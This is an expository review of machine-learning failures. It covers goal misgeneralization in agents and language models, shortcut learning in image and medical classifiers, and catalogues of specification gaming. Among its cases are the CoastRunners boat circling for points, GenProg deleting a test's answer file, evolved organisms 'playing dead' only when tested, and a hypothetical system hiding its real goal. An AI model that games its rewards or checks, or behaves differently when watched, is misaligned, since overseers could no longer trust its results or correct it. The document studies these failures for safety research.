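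The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and rarer still with a larger share. As a rough estimate, if an agent that always runs right hits a randomly placed coin half the time, it loses an average of 5 points on those levels, but only 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points per level overall, or 1% of the maximum. An engineer watching the average score could easily overlook this difference, but it was enough to change what the agents learned.

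Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position only within the last fifth of each training level. Their agent then found coins anywhere. The equivalent in the tank story would be adding a few photographs of tanks in sunshine.

Small changes to the training levels don't always work so well. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

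*CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, in which an agent keeps learning from levels with moved coins but receives no information about rewards there. The paper reports that this agent learned the intended goal. Like the other remedies, this one requires developers to have examples of the new situation before the failure matters. Shah and colleagues consider anticipating all the relevant differences a core difficulty.

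### What counts as the wrong goal

The CoinRun agent could have learned either to go right or to head for the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, and it kept running right all 114 times it got there.

The agent had two parts, an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate was highest next to the wall, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference to it. One training run had therefore given the actor and the critic different wrong standards, rather than storing a single goal somewhere in the network.

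A low score is also weak evidence of a wrong goal, because the agent may simply be lost. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two explanations of the path *τ* that an agent takes:

*p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) · *η*(*R*)

*p*<sub>device</sub>(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) · *η*(*d*)

The first sum runs over possible goals *R* and the second over fixed rules of behavior *d* that have no goal. The prior probability of each goal or rule is *η*. If the reward is low but *p*<sub>agent</sub> is larger on average than *p*<sub>device</sub>, the case counts as goal misgeneralization.

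They tried this on artificial paths through a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which compares training methods meant to prevent the failure, uses a more practical check. It confirms that agents with low scores still perform well on levels where the two goals coincide, and that they achieve the unintended goal well on levels where the two differ.

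Shah and colleagues apply the term to any learning system and count the wolf classifier as an example, with detecting snow as the unintended goal. The tank network would also qualify by that standard. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious and note that skills and goals are hard to separate in supervised learning. Their caution seems right here, because the wolf classifier never showed that it could recognize wolves, so it had no demonstrated skill to misapply.

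### Why a wrong goal can be worse than a wrong label

In Yudkowsky's version of the tank story, the network ends up doing no better than chance. A skilled agent with the wrong goal can do much worse than chance. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order and had learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed and scored far below an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe its penalties.

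Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) point out in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that the researchers had not designed the training to produce this fault. The researchers did introduce the misleading guide on purpose, so the case lies between a staged demonstration and a failure found by chance.

Two of Shah and colleagues' planned examples address the premise that a capable system will create situations unlike any in its training, which is the part of the risk argument that the tank story illustrates worst. In one, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained the agent in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in 200-step episodes.

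Once the agent had destroyed the monsters, shields were useless, but it kept collecting them at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced this situation and did not make the mistake.

In the other example, an agent earns points by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent never stops learning. It became good at chopping, cleared nearly all the trees in most runs, and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could die out, the agent wiped them out and could not recover.

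Even the tree agent is far from the machine in the risk essays, which understands that people might correct it and prevents them from doing so. Shah and colleagues illustrate that behavior with invented scenarios rather than experiments. In one, a programming system hides its real goal until it can safely act on it.

They also admit that many of their examples provide little information about how likely goal misgeneralization is, because they designed the examples to display it. They suggest taking features that stay fixed during training, changing each one in testing, and counting how often the change leads to the wrong goal.

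Writers on AI risk now use the coin experiment in some of the places where they once used the tank story. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the experiment to explain how an AI could learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. It suits that purpose better than the tank story because it actually happened and concerns what an agent pursues.

Some writers have also begun to overlook that researchers arranged the result. *Institutional AI* (2026) presents goal misgeneralization studies, including CoinRun, as the most direct evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". It mentions that the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, but "spontaneous" is misleading because the researchers had put the coin where going right would earn full points in every training level.

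### The same test on language models

Shah and colleagues staged a mild version of the failure with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten sample conversations in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3 after asking the user for the two unknown values. Gopher did well with expressions that had one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" before it answered. Every sample included at least one question, so the samples were also consistent with a rule of always asking a question before answering.

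Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used a design closer to CoinRun's. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always in position A. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on shuffled answers from the start.

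The smallest models mostly learned the shortcut. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% of the test questions right after training with shuffled answer positions. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, but the larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of theirs. This may be because a model that already solves nearly every problem gains little reward by switching to always choosing A.

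The training procedure probably made the shortcut easier to learn. In the first stage, the models answered with a letter and no written reasoning, and small models can rarely solve such problems in one step. The researchers never rewarded the reasoning itself, even in later stages.

Many of the affected models could still do the mathematics. A simple check compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer. It found that in 29% of its test answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the correct number and then chose the wrong option, usually A. A second language model, acting as judge, estimated 43%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the check gave 19% and the judge 66%, so the exact rate is very uncertain. But after shuffled training, the simple check found almost no such cases.

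Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The affected Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that option was in position A, and never when it was in position B. The test repeated a single question, but it shows how a model can make a harmful choice without preferring harm.

Further training on shuffled answers fixed some models but not others. Two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from other subjects. This remedy worked very well in CoinRun, where it was part of the training from the start, but here the researchers applied it after the models had learned the shortcut.

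Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, went well beyond planting a pattern in the data. They first taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The questions are otherwise identical. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

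The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A. Only Alice earned rewards, so training made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labeled B. The model could still have answered the questions labeled B, but Alice refused to.

In a later version, each question was labeled with a year. Training on questions labeled 2025 improved the model's answers to those questions, but it still did badly on those labeled 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 questions didn't improve its answers to the 2027 ones. A developer who retrained such a model after each failure would fix that year's problem but see a new one the next year. Barzdukas and colleagues call their models existence proofs and don't expect them to resemble natural failures closely. Because they wrote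 the characters' behavior themselves, their results show that training can select a policy that fails later, but not that ordinary training would create one.

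## Failures found in models built in good faith

Researchers have also found faults like the tank network's in models that their developers meant to work. Nobody planted the misleading patterns, so these cases show that ordinary data collection can produce them. The cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, because researchers are more likely to write up a model when they find a fault in it. They also differ greatly in how much the fault reduced accuracy and how close the model came to practical use.

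### Bubbles in the alcohol

Thomas Dietterich's insect classifier is the closest first-hand match to the tank story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a comment in which he described it. His project had specimens from 54 classes of insects, stored in vials of alcohol in boxes sorted by class. The students he hired photographed one box, and so one class, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so the bubbles in a photograph indicated the insect's class.

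The classifier did surprisingly well. Then a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect a model's output, showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich advised randomizing always, "even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had picked vials at random from all the boxes, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many kinds of insect. Random selection would also have protected against a change of lamp or camera that nobody had thought about.

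Dietterich was describing his own project, which makes his account better evidence than any version of the tank story. But he gave no accuracy figures, so nobody can tell how badly the classifier would have done without the bubbles. He didn't mention any use of the classifier outside the project.

### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault that others can check, involving PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. About a fifth of the horse pictures came from one online collection and had its copyright tag near the bottom.

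They compared an older type of classifier, the Fisher vector classifier, with a deep neural network. The Fisher vector classifier summarizes the edges and textures in each region of a picture and computes a weighted sum of the results. The neural network was trained first on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs, and then on PASCAL pictures. The two were almost equally good at recognizing horses, with average precision of 80.45 and 81.60 out of 100.

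To find out what each classifier relied on, the researchers used a method that works backward from the output and divides it among the pixels. If *f*(*x*) is the output for picture *x* and *R<sub>p</sub>* is the share that goes to pixel *p*, then

Σ *R<sub>p</sub>* = *f*(*x*)

Coloring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap. The deep network's heatmap for a tagged picture was brightest on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's was brightest on the tag. Editing the pictures confirmed this. When the researchers removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognized the horse, but the deep network's result barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier classified the car as a horse.

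The usual test could not expose this fault because the tag was about as common in the test pictures as in the training pictures. The older classifier also recognized many horses by the hurdles at riding events and most boats by the water under them, and it labeled a shipwreck on dry land an airplane. It was a research model, and the paper mentions no practical use of it.

The deep network had a fault of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 categories. They found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect the odd groups. For some airplane pictures, the heatmaps were brightest along the top and bottom edges. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the rectangular ones by repeating the pixels at the border. This added plain blue bands to pictures of airplanes in flight, and the network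 had learned to treat them as evidence of an airplane. When the researchers filled the space with random noise instead, the network's score for "airplane" fell sharply.

The network still recognized airplanes mainly by their shape, so this fault was much milder than the older classifier's. But it spread further, because the researchers had put the network in a public library of downloadable models.

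Lapuschkin and colleagues named such models after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioner's face. Geirhos and colleagues use a more general term, shortcut learning, for learning a rule that succeeds on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), treats the two ideas as equivalent. Geirhos and colleagues argue that many apparently separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem, and that animals and students take shortcuts too. Their account explains why a good test score is not enough, but it doesn't predict whether a given model will take a shortcut, or which one.

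### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reproduced a well-known published neural network design and trained it in the standard way on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They then tested the trained models on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

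Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A network could therefore do well by identifying an image's source. A separate network trained to do this identified the correct institution for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but there were many others. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

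The table shows the pneumonia network's AUC after training on images from both institutions. The AUC is the chance that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed images. Given the two pneumonia rates, about 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. The ranking's AUC is the average of these two shares, about 0.86.

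The middle rows suggest that the network did not really get worse in Indiana, although the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 looks like a milder version of the Pentagon's test. Within a single institution, where recognizing the source is no help, the network scored 0.805 or less. The mixed test had exaggerated its skill, which carried over to Indiana reasonably well. The Indiana figure is uncertain, though, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

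Zech and colleagues then deliberately changed how the pneumonia cases were split between the two institutions, keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both institutions had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the mixed images and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the mixed images and 0.641 on the Indiana images. The larger difference in rates greatly improved the network's score on the mixed images but probably made it worse at detecting pneumonia.

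The researchers also found a close parallel to the tank story within Mount Sinai. A network distinguished the emergency department's portable X-rays from those of the inpatient wards without a mistake in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers discovered the reversal only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the reversal could help a network predict the disease. It is unknown whether the pneumonia network used it.

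No patient was at risk from these networks, since the researchers only simulated a screening program.

### COVID-19 models that learned which collection an image came from

Early in the pandemic, many groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that several groups had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another. Any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly, as the weather matched the tanks in the story.

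DeGrave told Physics World that the published papers mostly gave directions for making a model, not the trained model. He and his colleagues therefore followed the directions and examined the models they built, so strictly speaking they found the fault in the directions. Their main training set combined 408 COVID-19 images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 images from NIH.

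The copies did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap remained when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a looser definition of a positive case did not fully explain it.

Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the letters that mark left and right, and some highlighted the corners of the image. To test whether the letters affected the network's output, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the image without the disease and divided them by about 280 in the other. When the researchers swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, at most four swaps had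 a larger effect.

Collecting all the images in one region did not solve the problem. Networks trained on X-rays from the Valencia region did well there and badly on the American and published images. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, is more encouraging about careful collection. It used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, and found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, a popular open collection. It found neither difference in three collections that medical professionals had put together, though each detector can find only the shortcut it was trained to find.

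Even testing a network at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a network may use a patient's sex or position under the scanner, which can correlate with COVID-19 at the new hospital too. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use of the published models was "rare or nonexistent", according to the Allen School (2021), where he was studying computer science. Doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, and hospitals worry about liability. One of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

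### A true pattern that could have harmed patients

In the best-known medical case, the pattern was real. In the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana and others trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression.

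The warning came from a different, less accurate model, which learned rules that people could read. It concluded that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project thought this was probably true of the patients in the data. Hospitals consider asthma a serious risk, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and get help faster.

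Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20% die without it, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The 11% is close to the real average, and the other two numbers are invented. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients is accurate for past patients. But if a hospital sends asthma patients home because their predicted risk is below average, 20% of them die. More test data from other hospitals would have confirmed the prediction if those hospitals also treated asthma patients aggressively.

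Acting on this model's predictions would have changed the care that made them true, whereas the tank network had no influence on the weather. The case is therefore a small example of how a system may help to create the situations in which it fails, which is the premise the tank story illustrates worst. Whether it is a mistake to count asthma as a good sign also depends on the model's purpose. As Caruana notes, an insurer that wants to know how many patients will survive would be right to do so.

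The team never confirmed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern, but they reasoned that it must have, since a cruder system had. They could have corrected for asthma. They worried more that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns they couldn't see, so they used logistic regression for the trial instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could fix it by changing one number.

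Their worry was probably justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the old data, which covered 14,199 patients, and it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression. It again linked asthma to lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with these other two conditions had also received earlier and more aggressive care.

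Two often-cited cases from skin cancer detection are harder to judge. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious spot with purple ink, and Winkler and colleagues found that a commercial network rated spots as more likely to be malignant once they were marked. Journalists reported that another network reacted similarly to photographs that included a ruler, which dermatologists tend to use to measure growths that worry them. Branwen lists both cases only as possible examples of dataset bias, because the ink or the ruler may be a real sign of a doctor's concern, and nobody has shown that using it makes the networks less accurate in practice.

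This objection is fair if the photographs come from dermatologists who mark and measure moles as before, but not if people photograph their own moles at home, where no doctor has marked or measured them. Even in a clinic, a doctor who wants a second opinion gains little from a network that repeats the first one. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube in the chest. A network that detects the tube might do well at every hospital, but it would miss the patients who haven't been treated yet.

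### Could the tank fault happen today?

Branwen, writing about the methods of 2017, thinks it "highly unlikely" that a modern image network would fail exactly as the tank network did and still be put to use. His main reasons are that developers normalize brightness, train on altered copies of each image, start from networks already trained on large datasets, and look at heatmaps. The failures found in models built in good faith mostly support his view for average image brightness, but they give much less reason to trust the same practices with other patterns.

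Normalization replaces each pixel value *x* with

*x*′ = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* is an average and *σ* measures how widely the values vary. Whether this removes brightness depends on which average the developer uses. Suppose cloudy photographs have an average brightness of 90 and sunny ones 165. If *μ* is each photograph's own average, both kinds end up with an average of 0 and the tank network's rule stops working. But many developers use a single average for the whole collection. With equal numbers of each kind, that average is 127.5, so the photographs end up 37.5 below zero and 37.5 above it (before the division by *σ*), and the rule works as well as ever. Neither method would hide the reversed X-rays at Mount Sinai, because reversing light and dark changes the sign of every normalized value.

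Altered copies help only if the alterations are large enough. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that cloudy photographs range from 70 to 110 in brightness and sunny ones from 140 to 190. Randomly brightening or darkening them by up to 20 extends the ranges to 50 to 130 and 120 to 210, which still barely overlap. Changes of up to 80 would mix them thoroughly. But no change of brightness would remove a copyright tag or a bubble. Someone has to suspect a pattern before choosing an alteration that breaks it. Preparing the images can also introduce a pattern, as it did when Lapuschkin and colleagues padded their airplane pictures.

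Pretraining, meaning training on a large dataset before the task at hand, has a mixed record of preventing such failures. Lapuschkin and colleagues think it helped their deep network ignore the copyright tag, because the network had already learned from ImageNet what horses look like. But the networks that learned to recognize which hospital or COVID-19 collection an image came from had also been pretrained on ImageNet. This may be partly because a network learns little about lungs from ordinary photographs. ImageNet also contains shortcuts. AI Weirdness' *When data is messy* (2020) recounts that researchers in Tübingen checked which pixels mattered most when a network recognized a tench, a kind of fish, and found human fingers, because most of the pictures showed people holding up their catch.

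Leask, Armstrong and Gorman tested the tank case by fine-tuning CLIP with pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. CLIP had already been trained on a huge number of captioned images. They report that this reproduced the faulty tank detector. Because the experiment was staged, it doesn't show that a developer would make this mistake or fail to notice it. But it does count against Branwen's argument that a pretrained network would not easily fall back on brightness. A network trained on captioned images has probably learned to recognize sunny and gloomy weather as well as tanks, so pretraining may make it easy to learn to classify the pictures by either.

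Larger models and more pretraining have not removed the problem since then. In two 2026 studies, extra pretraining made Shaya's radar network better at using the background, and Verma's larger language model lost more accuracy on new topics than the simple word counter did.

Heatmaps have the best record of the four practices, since they exposed the bubbles and the copyright tag. Branwen also cites the test in *Picasso*, in which covering the treads affected a network's recognition of a tank, while covering the sky hardly did. The tool covers one part of a picture at a time and records the probability the network then assigns to each label. Henderson and Rothe used VGG16, a standard pre-trained network, and a photograph of American soldiers with tanks from the First World War. A second kind of heatmap, which measures how much small changes to each pixel affect the output, was also brightest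 on the tank.

The test shows that an ordinary network can recognize a tank by its visible parts, but VGG16 never trained on the Army's photographs, so the test can't show what it would have learned from them. The same tool would produce a blank map for a network that measured only average brightness. Covering 2% of a picture can change its average brightness by at most 0.02 × 255, or about 5, so a cloudy photograph with an average of 90 would stay well below a cutoff of 125 whichever part the tool covered. Branwen reasonably expects a blank map to alarm a researcher.

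A more ordinary shortcut may go unnoticed. Google PAIR, a group that explains machine learning to the public, tried the covering method on a model that relied on a watermark. With a fine grid, the method covers only one small square at a time, so the map did not mark the watermark. Janizek told the Allen School that a COVID-19 model might seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that its problems became clear only over many images.

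People also have to act on what they see. DeGrave and colleagues cite six published COVID-19 systems for their badly confounded data. The papers on three of them have "explainable" or "interpretability" in their titles, so the developers evidently cared about explaining their models, but they still trained them on that data.

Testing on fresh data from a different source is often a better safeguard, because it can reveal a fault without anyone having to guess what the network has learned. Branwen mentions a contest to classify fish in photographs from fishing boats, in which Gidi Shperber's network did very well at first and then failed on the organizers' validation images. The boat in a picture had been enough to predict the fish. In the tank story, the Pentagon finds the fault the same way.

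Branwen also argues that if dataset bias were a serious and common problem, people could name many deployed systems that it had made entirely useless. The failures described here fit his view fairly well. None of these models is known to have harmed a patient, and most of those tested on new data kept some of their accuracy. He also cites a 2011 comparison of image datasets in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% on another dataset, and no classifier's accuracy fell to near zero.

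But a model can do harm without being "entirely useless". A medical model that works at one hospital and loses half its performance at the next could do more harm than one that fails everywhere, because its good record at the first would encourage people to trust it. The shortage of known cases in real use is also weak evidence that there are few, because researchers can examine public datasets and published recipes much more easily than products. DeGrave said that complete information about where hospitals had installed the COVID-19 models was unavailable.

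## Curated lists of systems that gamed their objectives

Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* debunks the tank story and ends with a section called "Alternative Examples", which lists about thirty entries people can use instead. Most concern a different fault, specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. When the system learns from a reward signal, people usually call this reward hacking.

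### How the lists arose

People on LessWrong had been asking for real cases for years. Replies in the thread that quoted Yudkowsky's tank story and asked about serious damage included an anecdote about a dog whose owner had taught it to roll over while he sat on the floor. When he gave the command from a chair, the dog shuffled sideways into a wall. In another LessWrong post, Stuart Armstrong collected examples of AI systems behaving badly.

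Branwen knew of only one comprehensive collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) by Joel Lehman and colleagues. It covers programs, circuits and simulated creatures that researchers evolve on computers by copying the best performers with random changes.

On 2 April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, announced a master list of such systems. In the announcement, which Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* reproduces, she links to the collections by Branwen, by Lehman and colleagues, and by the researcher Alex Irpan, and invites anyone to submit a case. To qualify, a solution must literally satisfy the stated objective but fail to solve the problem the designer had in mind, and it must clearly be a hack and not merely a poor solution. The announcement sets no standard for how good the source must be.

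The list began with 30 examples. Two years later, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) counted around 60. One public copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. A later copy has 69, the newest from 2023. It is mistitled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, which is the fault of the agent that ran past the coin. DeepMind (2022) collects such cases in a separate spreadsheet. Longterm Wiki describes Krakovna's list as having "hundreds of examples", which would mean at least 200, nearly three times as many as in the later copy.

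Seven of the nine entries that appear only in the later copy are about models that generate text or images. One is clearly a hack, in which an image generator that researchers rewarded for matching its users' requests wrote the words "five tigers" instead of drawing the animals. In another, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted that a date in December 2022 was still in the future. The entry lists the chatbot's objective as predicting the most likely next word, but insisting on a wrong date does not obviously game that objective.

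### The boat that never finished

The best-known entry comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was testing reinforcement learning on CoastRunners, a video game that players understand as a boat race. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they added the game to an internal benchmark and trained an agent to maximize the score.

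The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

An example with invented numbers shows how circling can score more points than racing. Suppose each target is worth 100 points and a boat hits 20 of them in a 90-second race, for 2,000 points. A boat that circles in the lagoon and hits three targets every ten seconds scores 2,700 in the same time. A 500-point bonus for finishing would still leave the circling boat ahead. A 1,000-point bonus would put the racing boat ahead if the game stopped after 90 seconds, but after three minutes the circling boat would have 5,400 points.

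One remedy is to reward a change in position instead of an event. Let *Φ* measure how far along the course the boat is, and let each move earn

*F* = *Φ*(new position) − *Φ*(old position)

Under a potential-based reward, a boat that goes around in a circle ends where it started, so its rewards add up to zero. Krakovna and colleagues note that extra rewards of any other kind, added to help an agent learn, can change which strategy is best. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. At one point per meter, a lap that took it 10 meters closer and then 10 meters farther away would earn 10 points under their rule and none under a potential-based reward.

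Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's points as an extra reward of this sort, but in OpenAI's account they were the game's own score. The researchers had trusted a ready-made measure, which is a much easier mistake to make than adding a clumsy incentive.

OpenAI documented the case well, naming the game and publishing a video of the boat in the lagoon. The 20% figure is harder to assess because the post doesn't give the scores or the number of training runs and human players. Nobody planted the fault, so it counts as a found failure, although it did no harm outside the game.

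### The same fault with other methods

Specification gaming also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by trying random changes and keeping those that score best. One test compared the repaired program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so the two matched. To fix a sorting program, GenProg made it return an empty list, which counts as sorted.

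PlayFun, which plays Nintendo games, did something similar when it was about to lose at Tetris. It paused the game indefinitely.

A simulated robot hand learned from people who watched it on video and judged whether it was grasping a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked to them like grasping. They rewarded this because they couldn't judge depth in the video, not because they were careless about what they wanted.

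The case closest to the worries in AI risk essays involves digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. A researcher wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to "play dead" in the test environment and copy themselves quickly outside it. When he varied the test so that they could not recognize it, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so many of them still passed the test. Deleting the organisms that failed was enough to select for ones that behaved differently during the test, even though the programs had no plans or motives.

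*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides cases like these into two overlapping groups. In one, the reward is flawed, as with the boat. In the other, the reward may be reasonable but the environment has a bug or an omission, such as a file of answers that the program can delete. The usual fix is to change the reward in the first group and the environment in the second.

### From a wrong concept to a wrong objective

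These examples show a different problem from the tank story. The tank network had a sound objective but poor data. The boat had plenty of good data, since it could practice in the same game on which the researchers would judge it. It learned to score well, but the score was the wrong objective.

Shah and Krakovna, in *AGI safety course workbook*, classify failures of AI systems by whether the training data, including any rewards, was incorrect and whether the system competently pursues a goal. In specification gaming, the data was incorrect and the system competently pursues a goal. In goal misgeneralization, the data was correct but the system competently pursues an unintended goal. If the data was correct but the system is not competent, they call the failure capability misgeneralization. The tank network's labels were correct, so by this scheme its failure was not specification gaming.

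Some entries in the lists are nonetheless much closer to the tank story than to the boat. In one, researchers evolved neural networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but presented the two kinds alternately, and the networks learned only the order. The later copy of Krakovna's list does not include this entry, which makes sense if the list is about objectives.

Two evolved circuits are harder to classify. One was supposed to produce a regular oscillation, and did so by acting as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Branwen asks whether this is really dataset bias, with the laboratory as the dataset, because the circuit did what its designers wanted as long as it stayed there. The other circuit, which told two audio tones apart, worked perfectly only within the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved.

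Some writers ignore the distinction. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) counts Zech and colleagues' X-ray networks as reward hackers because they identified the hospital instead of the disease. This broad definition would also make the tank network a reward hacker, but it obscures a practical difference. Training on X-rays from hospitals with equal pneumonia rates would have removed the X-ray networks' shortcut, whereas more practice at CoastRunners would only have made the boat better at circling.

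### Is a wrong objective worse?

Branwen worries more about systems that do the wrong thing well than about systems that do the right thing badly because people collected data carelessly. One reason is that progress in AI makes the first problem worse. If the reward is wrong, "the better the algorithm is, the more useless (or dangerous) it becomes". Krakovna and colleagues agree that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

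Branwen's warning that reward hacking may appear abruptly is reasonable. Suppose that a loophole scores higher than any honest strategy, and that each new strategy an agent tries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The probability that the agent has found it after *n* tries is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and over 99.99% after 10,000. A developer who tested a small version of the system would probably see honest behavior, but an agent trained a hundred times longer would almost certainly exploit the loophole.

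The calculation assumes that the loophole scores higher than honest play, but some entries in Branwen's list do not fit that assumption. In two of them, a more skillful agent would have less reason to use the exploit. Agents that play Road Runner learn to die deliberately near the end of the first level so that they can repeat part of it, which earns them more points than they can get in the second level. William Saunders and colleagues called this a local optimum, meaning a strategy that no small change improves although better ones exist, and added that a human player would never get stuck in it. An agent playing Ultimate Mortal Kombat 3 had to fight two opponents in a match it could not win normally. It wore down the first, then paced back and forth until time ran out, which counted as a win and let it avoid the second.

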